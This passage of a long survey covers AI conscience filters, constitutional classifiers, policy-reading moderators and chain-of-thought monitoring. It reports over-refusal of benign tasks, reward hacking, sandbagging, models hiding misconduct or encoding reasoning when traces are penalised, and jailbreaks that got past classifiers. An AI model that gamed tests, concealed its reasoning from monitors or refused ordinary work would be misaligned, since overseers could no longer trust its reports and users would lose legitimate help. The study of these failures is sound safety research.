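| Benign tasks refused (AgentHarm) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 5% | about 75%, later about 50% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% | 52.3%, later 2.27% |

The "later" figures date from after the developers revised the superego's instructions. The abstract gives the 100% figure, but the version that left benign tasks alone refused 96.6% of the harmful ones. That is still a large improvement on the model alone, with no additional false alarms.

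The developers ran the tests themselves but did not fully control the scoring, since a classifier supplied with HarmBench judged the answers on that benchmark and AgentHarm has its own metrics. They also revised the instructions after examining which benign AgentHarm tasks the superego had refused, then measured again on the same benchmark. They say they wrote no rules for particular test items, but the 2.27% does not come from new cases. At an intermediate stage, reviewers manually checked 19 refused "benign" tasks and judged 11 refusals appropriate, 3 debatable and 5 wrong. The developers do not name the reviewers, and they take the result as a sign that the superego's judgments may have been better than the benchmark's labels.

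The main limitation is that the superego ran these benchmarks with the universal floor as its primary constitution. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about the personal constitutions that give the system its name. Experiments on a nut-allergy constitution and on conflicts between constitutions have designs but no reported results, and a user satisfaction study was still only planned.

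One pilot test involved a constitution with a hidden purpose. It contained an instruction to override requests on a certain topic and have the agent write a poem about trees instead. The superego followed the instruction at first and began to refuse only after users had activated the module repeatedly, which Watson and colleagues describe as "almost intuitive suspicion". The initial failure to refuse matters more for someone who downloads a stranger's constitution from a marketplace.

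### Who should write the protocol

Jahn and colleagues say the moral advisor could be a user, an overseer, an expert committee, a constitution produced by public deliberation, or a mixture of these. They add that the same machinery could apply laws and company policies. Whether TherapAI honors the patient's request not to intervene depends on the choice of advisor.

A committee of therapists and ethicists has seen how such cases end, including some in which people who asked to be left alone were later grateful that others ignored the request. It can also state its reasons in the form GRACE needs. But professionals disagree among themselves, the patient did not choose them, and their expertise in therapy does not determine how much weight a person's liberty should get.

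Watson and colleagues argue that users should choose the values the system enforces, because static, uniform guidelines miss what matters to particular people and no developer can anticipate every religious rule, allergy or taste. This argument is persuasive for a shopping list, but less so when the plan affects someone else, as with the employer who wants a patient's file, or when the user is in a crisis and would choose different settings a week later.

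With the superego agent, too, users make only some of the ethical choices. Its universal floor draws on an initiative in which some of its developers take part, and their revisions show how much such a floor can determine. One new instruction was to assume that anyone with access to an account is authorised to use it. This makes sense for someone automating their own email, but it also helps a jealous partner who has found out a password.

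Companies can argue from practical knowledge and responsibility. The company that runs TherapAI sees failures across all its patients, can correct a rule the same afternoon, and is the obvious party to sue if the rule was bad. But it also saves money if fewer cases go to a human, and it may lose a customer over an emergency call that proves unnecessary. Matthias saw the same conflict of interest in armies that govern their own robots.

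Law has the advantage of binding the company too. Legislatures make it in public, courts can hear complaints from people who never accepted the terms of service, and a therapist's duties of confidentiality do not depend on a company's profits. However, law is slow, differs between countries, and does not settle most of what an assistant might say in a conversation.

Public deliberation, for instance in an assembly of randomly selected citizens, gives people the best reason to accept the rules. It can include people who never use the system but are affected by it. But an assembly produces general principles, and someone still has to apply them to the man in the park. A majority can also write rules that a minority finds intolerable.

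These claims are strongest on different matters, so it is sensible to combine them. Users can decide what concerns only themselves, within legal limits, and professionals can advise on cases that need their knowledge. The company has to run the system, but it should not make the final decision on rules that affect its income. But when the patient says no and the committee says yes, GRACE requires someone to have ranked one above the other, and whoever sets that ranking effectively decides what the protocol does.

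### When the principles themselves conflict

Having a single author would not remove the difficulty, because one person's principles can also conflict. Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, argue that AI constitutions usually fail where principles conflict, and seldom because they leave out a value. They propose that a system should detect a conflict, classify it, settle it by an explicit rule, tell the user which trade-off it made, and log the decision. It would classify a conflict by whether better measurement would make it disappear. If TherapAI could detect that the patient was quoting a song, nobody would need to choose between his wishes and his safety.

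For real conflicts, they give each moral theory a weight, called a credence. They multiply each theory's score for an action by that theory's credence, add the results, and choose the action with the highest total. In an invented example for the second message, a theory centred on autonomy gives "follow the wish" 0.6 and "report" 0.4, while a theory centred on protecting life gives them 0 and 1.

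| Credences (autonomy, life) | Follow the wish | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

A modest change in the credences reverses the verdict, and a log can show this. The result also depends on the scale. Hughes and Nguyen provisionally suggest rescaling each theory's scores for the permitted actions to range from 0 to 1. With two options, the autonomy theory would then give 1 and 0 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, and following the wish would win under both sets of credences. Someone still has to choose the credences and the scale, although the arithmetic makes those choices visible.

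They suggest that when small changes like this reverse the result, the system should report that there is no clear answer and offer a few options or pass the case to a human. Their only test uses a small set of cases in which the framework defines the expected behaviour, so it checks whether a system follows the procedure. They have not yet compared the results with independent human judgement.

### Whether a machine can reason morally at all

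Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, thinks the whole enterprise has a mathematical limit, at least for machines that infer their moral principles from data. The argument has four steps:

1. To reason morally is to ask whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether it is consistent with one's earlier commitments.
2. A machine answers such questions by running a program.
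3. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. This is the halting problem.
4. So nobody can guarantee that the machine will always reach a decision, and an agent without that guarantee is not a moral agent.

Passamonti's example is a military drone that may never decide between its options.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Turing's result rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program finishes, but engineers can still prove that a particular program does. Baum and colleagues' agent, for instance, examines every combination of its rules. With three rules there are 8 combinations and with 30 there are about a billion, so the search may be far too slow, but it ends. A designer can also set a time limit and a default action, although doing nothing is not always safe,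 as the man in the park shows. The fourth step also sets a stricter standard for machines than for people, who sometimes agonise until it is too late but are still moral agents.

One could also object, without the mathematics, that a program only manipulates symbols and does not understand harm. Jahn and colleagues do not contest this. They treat the system as if it were a moral agent, without claiming that it is one. That may be enough for a filter, which can reach the right verdict and stop the clinic's email without understanding shame. But a program that understands nothing cannot be blamed for a wrong verdict, so responsibility stays with the people who wrote its rules and chose its advisor.

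## Written-policy classifiers around commercial AI models

GRACE exists mainly as a design, but millions of people already encounter conscience filters in the form of classifiers that companies run alongside their language models. These classifiers enforce a policy written in ordinary prose. Most look for a few named harms, such as help with weapons, hacking or self-harm, and they don't judge morality as a whole.

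Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generates examples from its written policy and trains a classifier on them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that takes a policy as input with each case and outputs its reasoning.

### Training a filter from a list of rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call their policy a constitution. It lists kinds of content that the filter should allow and kinds it should block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers turn the list into a filter in four steps:

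1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every item, both allowed and forbidden.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that people design to get around a model's safeguards.
3. The researchers add harmless requests from contractors, so that the filter also learns what ordinary use looks like.
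4. They train one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer.

As the model writes, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. In an early test, a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag, so correctly flagging an answer did not always stop it.

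About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the first prototype for prize money, and none found one jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers.

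Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the new version of the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The computation required rose by 23.7%.

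In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to jailbreak a model guarded by a filter. Of the 339 participants who passed at least one question, four passed all eight, and one of those four used a jailbreak that Anthropic classed as universal, meaning it worked on every question. The attackers had an advantage because an automatic grader immediately told them whether they had succeeded and Anthropic did not update the filter during the trial.

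### Reading the question and the answer together

An answer that looks harmless alone can look harmful when read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It was harder to get around but used 50% more compute, so they added a first check that uses little compute.

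The first check is a probe, a simple formula that reads the numbers the guarded model computes internally while it writes. The probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, z, and compares the result with a threshold:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this kind of cascade to a 2001 program that found objects in images, using a quick test to reject most negative examples.

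| Version | Cost of filter (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attacks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is very large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the computing the guarded model uses.

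The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% compares two different measures. The 2025 figure, 0.38 percentage points, is an increase in refusals in a small sample. The new figure, 0.05%, is the share of a month's traffic that the filter flagged while running in the background. That is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table.

The figure for weaknesses is based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, testers would have expected to find three or four, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new filter is probably more robust, but this test alone does not establish that.

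### Reading the policy at the time of judgement

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes two inputs, a policy and the content to judge. It comes in two sizes, and anyone can download it and supply their own policy. The developer decides whether it checks users' messages, an AI model's answers or whole conversations.

OpenAI trained the internal version of this tool by rewarding a model for matching the judgements of human experts. The model therefore learned how to apply policies in general, while a classifier trained on examples has to infer the policy from the labels.

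OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts. For the clinic whose assistant sends out patients' records, it might look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Decide whether the email breaks a rule. Return the verdict, the rule number and a short reason. |
| Definitions | A "record" is any document about a patient's health. |
| Criteria | R1: the email sends a record to someone the consent form does not name. R2: it sends more than the form permits. An email that does neither is acceptable. |
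| Examples | A certificate sent to the employer named on the form is acceptable. The full file sent to the same employer breaks R2. |

Given the consent form and the email with the full file attached, the model should return a violation of R2, with the reason that the form permits only a certificate.

The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests including an instruction to send ambiguous cases to a human. It also recommends stating which rule applies when two conflict. Early tests suggest that the best length for a policy is 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly a page.

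When a classifier outputs a rule number and a reason, a reviewer using the ethical audit trail can see which rule to fix. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including wording that does not reflect the policy they are applying. The reviewer therefore needs to check the logged reason against the email. Anyone who reads a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct faces the same problem.

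In OpenAI's hardest test, the model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. The larger version was right on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning version and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. A model that was 93% accurate on each of ten policies would get all ten right only about 48% of the time if its errors were independent. On two public datasets that needed a single verdict, the larger version scored 82.9% and 79.3% on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

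OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the policy reader. The policy reader is slow, and each additional policy slightly reduces its accuracy.

Other developers have since built similar filters. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) has an optional mode that lists the violated categories for people who review or audit its decisions. *LPG* (2026) reduces the delay by having the model pick out the relevant rules and assess only those, but a rule that the model fails to select cannot affect the verdict.

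### After a flag

OpenAI lets whoever installs gpt-oss-safeguard decide how to respond to its results. In its own products, OpenAI blocks some unsafe images and videos during generation. In other cases, the check runs in the background, so the user gets a quick answer and OpenAI can still intervene later.

When Anthropic's 2025 filter flagged an exchange, it stopped the answer. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the company instead sends most flagged requests to a less capable model and notifies the user. False alarms do less harm this way, since a student with an innocent question still gets an answer. The fallback also lets the company set a lower threshold for flagging. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes Fable's safeguards as "deliberately conservative".

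According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger the switch, but an immunologist reported triggering it with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered it.

Anthropic had planned to weaken answers to requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that critics thought this broke a basic expectation that a tool will either do what the user asks or openly refuse. Anthropic dropped the plan within about a day and made the switch visible for these requests too. Silent weakening would also have damaged customers' audit trails. The log would have shown a complete answer to a permitted question, and a reviewer could not have told whether the model had failed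 or the filter had intervened.

The newer Claude Opus models work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the filters also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for looser checks on some models.

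### The cost of changing a rule

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows how much work a revision takes when a filter is trained on examples. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked because it judged that the model could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon. It then rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. This took several weeks and cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

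Retraining can also close a specific gap. After a bypass of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards was reported, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The figure applies only to that technique.

A developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can change a rule by editing the written policy, and the change applies to the next request. OpenAI recommends testing the new wording on old cases first to find definitions that are too broad. The model doesn't need retraining, but it has to reason through the policy for every request, which takes more computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for this kind of safety reasoning.

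Policy readers therefore suit rules that change often or apply to few cases. A trained classifier is better for a stable rule that a company must apply to every message.

### Misses against wrongful refusals

Independent tests of these filters are scarce. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers, including purpose-built filters and general language models instructed to look for harm. It left out Anthropic's classifiers because outsiders cannot install them separately, so the figures for those come from Anthropic.

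The best dedicated filter caught 94.9% of plainly harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. The test excluded borderline requests, which would have been harder to classify. With a sample that small, the filter's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 wrongful refusals per million harmless requests.

The filters did much worse when Waibl and colleagues made harmless requests look like jailbreaks. The typical dedicated detector flagged about half of these requests, and the typical general model flagged about 14%. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest recall on attacks, at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. It had apparently learned to detect the style of an attack rather than harmful content.

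Newer models mostly reduced false alarms rather than misses, sometimes with a loss of recall. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the false-positive rate fell from 15.9% to 12.5%, while recall fell from 90.5% to 86.4%. Which model is better depends on how much harm a miss would do, so a company guarding against biological weapons would probably prefer GPT-5.2, and one screening homework questions would probably prefer GPT-5.4.

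### When violations are rare

False alarms matter more as violations become rarer. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are violations, and the filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 95 of the violations. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 acceptable actions, or about 5,000. The share of flags that are real is

95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

To make half the flags real at the same recall, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about one acceptable action in 10,500.

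A second check can get closer to this. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real violations it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms, and that a human then needs three minutes for each remaining flag:

| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 95 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.9% | 47% |
| Violations missed | 5 | 10 |
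| Human review time | 255 hours | 9.5 hours |

The workload falls by 96%, but the number of misses doubles because both checks must flag a violation for it to be caught. The second check cannot catch anything the first lets through, so designers set the first to flag generously, as Anthropic does with its probe. OpenAI also uses small classifiers with high recall to select the content that its slower model reads.

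At Anthropic's published rates, a million exchanges would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If 100 of those exchanges were real violations and the system refused them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would still be wrong.

The 2% in the example may be optimistic, because the second check receives only the cases that the first one flagged, which are the most confusing part of the traffic. It helps if the two checks make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and classifier agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier gave better protection.

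With only the first check, a human reviewer would see one real violation in about 54 flags. A reviewer who has dismissed fifty harmless cases in a row will probably read the next one less carefully and miss more real violations. The reviewer would also read thousands of private exchanges in which nobody did anything wrong.

Reviewing only flagged actions would never reveal the violations the filter missed. In the example, 5 violations remain among about 995,000 unflagged actions, and a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of containing one. A company that wants to know the filter's recall has to plant violations and count how many the filter catches.

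False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because a single job involves many actions. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, an acceptable job of 200 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. At 0.05%, the chance is still about 10%.

### Why narrow harms suit these filters better than fairness or honesty

This kind of filter works best when the violation is visible in the text and experts largely agree on what counts as one, as with instructions for making a nerve agent.

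Fairness often cannot be judged from a single output. A letter refusing a loan may be polite and give a valid reason, and it becomes evidence of discrimination only when a reviewer finds that the bank approved similar applicants from another group. A filter that reads one letter at a time cannot make this comparison, but a reviewer with an audit trail of all the letters could.

Honesty depends on facts outside the text. If the clinic's assistant writes "I have sent your certificate", the sentence is true only if the email program sent it. A filter could check this claim against a delivery receipt, but it would need a separate source for almost every other kind of claim. The assistant can also mislead by leaving something out, and then the filter has no forbidden sentence to find.

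Disagreement causes trouble earlier, when people label the training data. A classifier for "unfair" answers needs thousands of labelled examples, and if the labellers disagree, it learns a blurred average of their views. A model that reads a written policy doesn't need those labels, but it still needs criteria, and a rule such as "treat people fairly" leaves nearly all the judgement to the model.

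Developers can sometimes derive a narrow rule from a broad value. "Do not state an age limit in a job advertisement" and "do not claim to be human" are easy to check. Such rules are useful, but an assistant could obey all of them and still give older people worse career advice than younger people.

Even narrow categories of harm have unclear boundaries. Anthropic points out that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, so research on a poison may also be research on a medicine. The company can justify blocking some of this work because missing a single dangerous request might contribute to a catastrophe, but preventing an occasional tactless remark would not justify blocking the same share of conversations.

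### Filters and values trained into the model

Companies also train the guarded models themselves to refuse harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed, using a random sample of prompts from their testing programme:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
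| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low partly because many testers got past the filters by changing the meaning of the forbidden questions, and so received less harmful answers. In the test with machine-generated attacks, safety training alone stopped 14%. That test was demanding because it included only attacks that had worked on a model without safety training. Still, both tests suggest that safety training offers little protection against determined attackers.

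Most users are not attackers, and for them the model's training matters more than the filter. Training influences every sentence the model writes, including its tone, what it mentions and how it responds to situations that no policy covers. A trained model can give a worried parent safety advice about a dangerous chemical without explaining how to make it, whereas a filter can only pass the answer, block it or send the request elsewhere. Fairness and honesty have to come mostly from training, because a filter can rarely detect when they are missing.

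Because a filter is separate from the main model, its developers can replace it without changing how the main model writes. It can also log each verdict, whereas safety training leaves no record of which rule made the model refuse.

OpenAI argues for "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, and trains its main reasoning models on the same safety policies that its filters apply. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on different cases. If training lets 10% of harmful requests through and the filter misses 5%, then 0.5% get past both when the failures are independent, and 5% do when the model also fails on every request the filter misses.

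A filter is unlikely to be completely independent of the model it guards. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from one of its own general models, and Anthropic's probe reads the internal state of the model it guards. The company also usually writes the policy for both the filter and the model, so a harm that the policy omits will be missing from the filter's rules and perhaps from the model's training.

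## Reading the reasoning that a model writes down

A reasoning trace looks like an ideal ethical audit trail because the model writes it in ordinary language while working on the task, so a reviewer doesn't have to ask for an explanation afterwards. In the clinic's case, the trace could show whether the assistant overlooked the consent form, misread it, or noticed the limit and sent the file anyway. Each would need a different remedy.

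The trace may be the only useful evidence of some kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released in September 2026, gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The model's actions alone may not show whether it failed on purpose.

However, a trace can be missing, misleading or too hard for a monitor to judge.

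### Four questions about a trace

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four properties:

| Property | Question | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can the reviewer get the trace? | The vendor may supply the full text, a summary or nothing |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation behind the answer? | The trace cites the consent form, but the urgent tone of the request may have decided the matter |
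| Monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the conduct better than a simple baseline can? | A monitor picks out improper emails that it has not seen before |
| Localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the model that causes the conduct? | Changing a few internal values stops the assistant from giving in to urgent requests |

Evidence for one property does not establish another. For example, a faithful trace may be too technical for the monitor to follow. Monitorability is easier to test than faithfulness because testers can arrange cases in which they know what the model did. To test faithfulness, they would need to know how the model computed its answer, which nobody can yet observe directly.

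### Raw traces and summaries

Li and colleagues describe four levels of access: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation that a user sees. Information can disappear at each step. A summary may leave out hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the clinic's assistant wrote "the form doesn't cover this, but they seem to be in a hurry", a summary might reduce it to "checked the consent form and sent the records". Li and colleagues did not measure this loss because they worked only with models whose internals and raw traces they could read.

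*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured a similar loss between the trace and the final answer by giving models misleading hints and comparing the two texts. A monitor that read only the answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which models acknowledged the hint's influence in the trace, and over 90% for two of the models. In 11.8% of cases, the models did not acknowledge the influence in either text, so reading the trace would not have been enough.

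Providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives developers only summaries, as a safety measure. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral provide raw traces. Both papers list Anthropic as returning raw traces to developers, but it is unclear whether this is true of its newer models, since the company blocks attempts to extract Claude Opus 5's internal reasoning.

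Even professional evaluators may lack access to a model's reasoning traces. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra and could see its traces on two of them. It had no access to traces from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

### What happens when training penalises the trace

Monitors that read traces can work well. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a monitor read the traces of models working on programming tasks. It looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the job, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor as highly reliable at catching this.

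Baker and colleagues penalised bad reasoning in the trace to train the model to stop triggering the monitor. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the model kept reward hacking, but its traces now looked harmless.

This makes sense because a model can avoid the penalty either by stopping the misconduct or by no longer writing about it. If developers penalise the clinic's assistant for writing "the form doesn't allow this, but I'll send the file", it may learn to write about the patient's return to work instead and still send the file. The developers would see fewer alarms and a cleaner audit trail, but the employer would still receive the diagnosis.

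Later studies found other ways the same problem can arise. McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised particular strings of text, and the models learned to encode their reasoning. Haskins and colleagues (2026) trained models only on documents that described a monitor, and the models learned to leave their misconduct out of the trace. Drori and colleagues (2025) reported that supervising a model's output can obscure its trace even when nobody grades the trace.

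Not all training has this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that training on tasks with automatically checkable answers can make traces easier to monitor, even when no one is aiming for that. The usual advice is therefore to reward the trace only for helping the model reach a good answer, and never for looking a particular way. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have argued for this, as have Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from several leading laboratories, in a 2025 paper.

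The drawback of this advice is that a developer who finds misconduct in traces must correct it without training on the traces themselves. Otherwise, the alarms may stop, and the developer can no longer treat their absence as evidence that the misconduct has stopped.

### From hints to a monitorability score

Models also leave things out of their written reasoning when nobody has trained them to. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions with a hint about the answer and checked whether the traces mentioned the hint when the models used it. If a model switches to the suggested answer only when the hint is present, the hint must have influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention that. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, cite the study as evidence that models can omit what influenced their answers even without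 an explicit incentive to conceal it.

OpenAI's monitorability suite, which Guan and colleagues published in December 2025, extends this approach to many tasks. A model does a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. The suite has three types of test:

- *Intervention.* The testers change something, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
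- *Process.* The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome.* The monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

The suite combines the monitor's two kinds of error into a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

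The clinic's filter, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, would score 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0, and one that flagged a random half of cases would score 0.25.

OpenAI reports that scores on these tests generally rise as traces get longer, and that monitors given the trace do substantially better than those given only the actions. Across the suite, most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

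A long trace does not guarantee a good score, however. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) states a minimum condition, I(Z; O | X) > 0, where X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. This means the trace must contain information about the output that the prompt does not already provide. Without that information, even a perfect monitor gains nothing by reading the trace, and a real monitor may fail to use the information even when it is present.

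### A jury that accepted plausible analyses

Li and colleagues found an example of such a failure. They asked three openly available models to check code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the reference answer as well as the code, the trace and the final answer, so their job was easier than that of most monitors.

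For the main model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury matched the human expert's label in 42% of cases. Always answering "correct" would have matched it in 53%. The jury was also below this baseline for the other two models. These are the combined results:

| Human label | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partly correct | Jury: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (34) | 4 | 27 | 3 |
| Partly correct (35) | 3 | 25 | 7 |
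| Correct (102) | 18 | 26 | 58 |

The jury labelled only 4 of the 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. Of its 25 "incorrect" verdicts, only those 4 were accurate, and 18 were given to analyses that were right.

In one case, a model claimed that hidden null characters in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. This flaw could not occur, because every function involved stops at the same null character. All three jurors still accepted the explanation, which was fluent and used the right vocabulary.

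The jury usually erred by being lenient, rating 27 of the 34 wrong analyses as partly correct rather than fully correct. A reviewer who treated "partly correct" as a warning would have caught 31 of the 34 but also flagged 44 of the 102 sound analyses. When Li and colleagues gave the jury a stricter standard that required quoted evidence from the code, it accepted almost nothing.

The 42% is probably lower than the jury would score on ordinary cases, because the researchers deliberately included many cases that the monitor had found difficult. A mixed jury of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did somewhat better. The cases were still possible to judge, since a second human expert who received the same inputs agreed moderately with the first (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's agreement with either expert was about 0.15.

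Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the written reasoning was connected to the model's computation. When they altered a pattern of internal values associated with identifying a flaw, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is modest evidence of a connection. It suggests that a monitor can fail for reasons other than an unfaithful trace, and that making the model write more would not necessarily help.

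An ethical reviewer faces a similar difficulty. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes that the consent form covers "occupational purposes", that a personnel office serves such purposes, and that the office may therefore receive the file. Nothing in the trace looks malicious, so a monitor has to know what the form permits and notice that the argument reads it too broadly. This is more like grading the security analyses than searching for an admission of wrongdoing.

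### A monitor that didn't need the trace

The other study by Li and colleagues had the opposite result. They took 398 multiple-choice questions and added a sentence in which a Stanford professor endorsed a wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B chose the professor's answer in 112 cases. In 48 of these, it had answered correctly without the sentence, so the professor's supposed opinion had plausibly changed its answer.

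One question concerned a speech about Jerusalem by Pope Urban II. The model correctly linked the speech to pilgrimages, but changed its answer to the reconstruction of trade routes when the professor preferred that. It did not change its answer when the user suggested the same alternative as a personal belief.

A monitor with the trace and the answer key then classified 22 selected cases as changed or unchanged, and got all of them right. But the changed cases all ended in the professor's answer and the unchanged ones in the correct answer, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. The monitor could detect the deference, but the test doesn't show that reading the trace helped.

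Most of the selected traces (73%) mentioned the professor. This does not prove that the traces are faithful, because a model can mention an influence without describing how it worked. To find the cause, the researchers copied internal values from runs without the professor into runs with him and checked whether the model's preference for the correct answer returned. They tried seven versions of this test. One search found promising places in the network, but follow-up tests did not confirm them.

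Li and colleagues caution that this does not make the traces unfaithful, since the influence may be spread across the network or their methods may be too weak to find it. A university that used this model as a tutor could flag answers like these for review, but would have no good basis for telling students that the trace shows how the tutor reached its answer.

### When the task requires written reasoning

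A model may leave an influence out of its written reasoning because it did not need to write anything down to reach its answer. It can pick the hinted answer at once and then write a justification. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that monitoring becomes much more reliable when a task is too hard to solve without written reasoning, because the model then has to write down the important steps.

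Bürger and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They counted written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Then they removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least a thousand traces with and without the fact.

Suppose the model is right in 50% of runs when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it does not. The fact must then have contributed to at least

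R = (50% − 40%) / 50% = 20%

of the correct answers. If only 1% of the traces behind those answers use the patient's sex in their reasoning, the monitorability score is 1% / 20% = 0.05. A score of 1 would mean that the traces cited the fact at least as often as it must have mattered.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and a clinical detail called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason, and both scores were close to zero. A language model labelled the traces, and its labels agreed with the researchers' own in 93% to 95% of the cases they checked.

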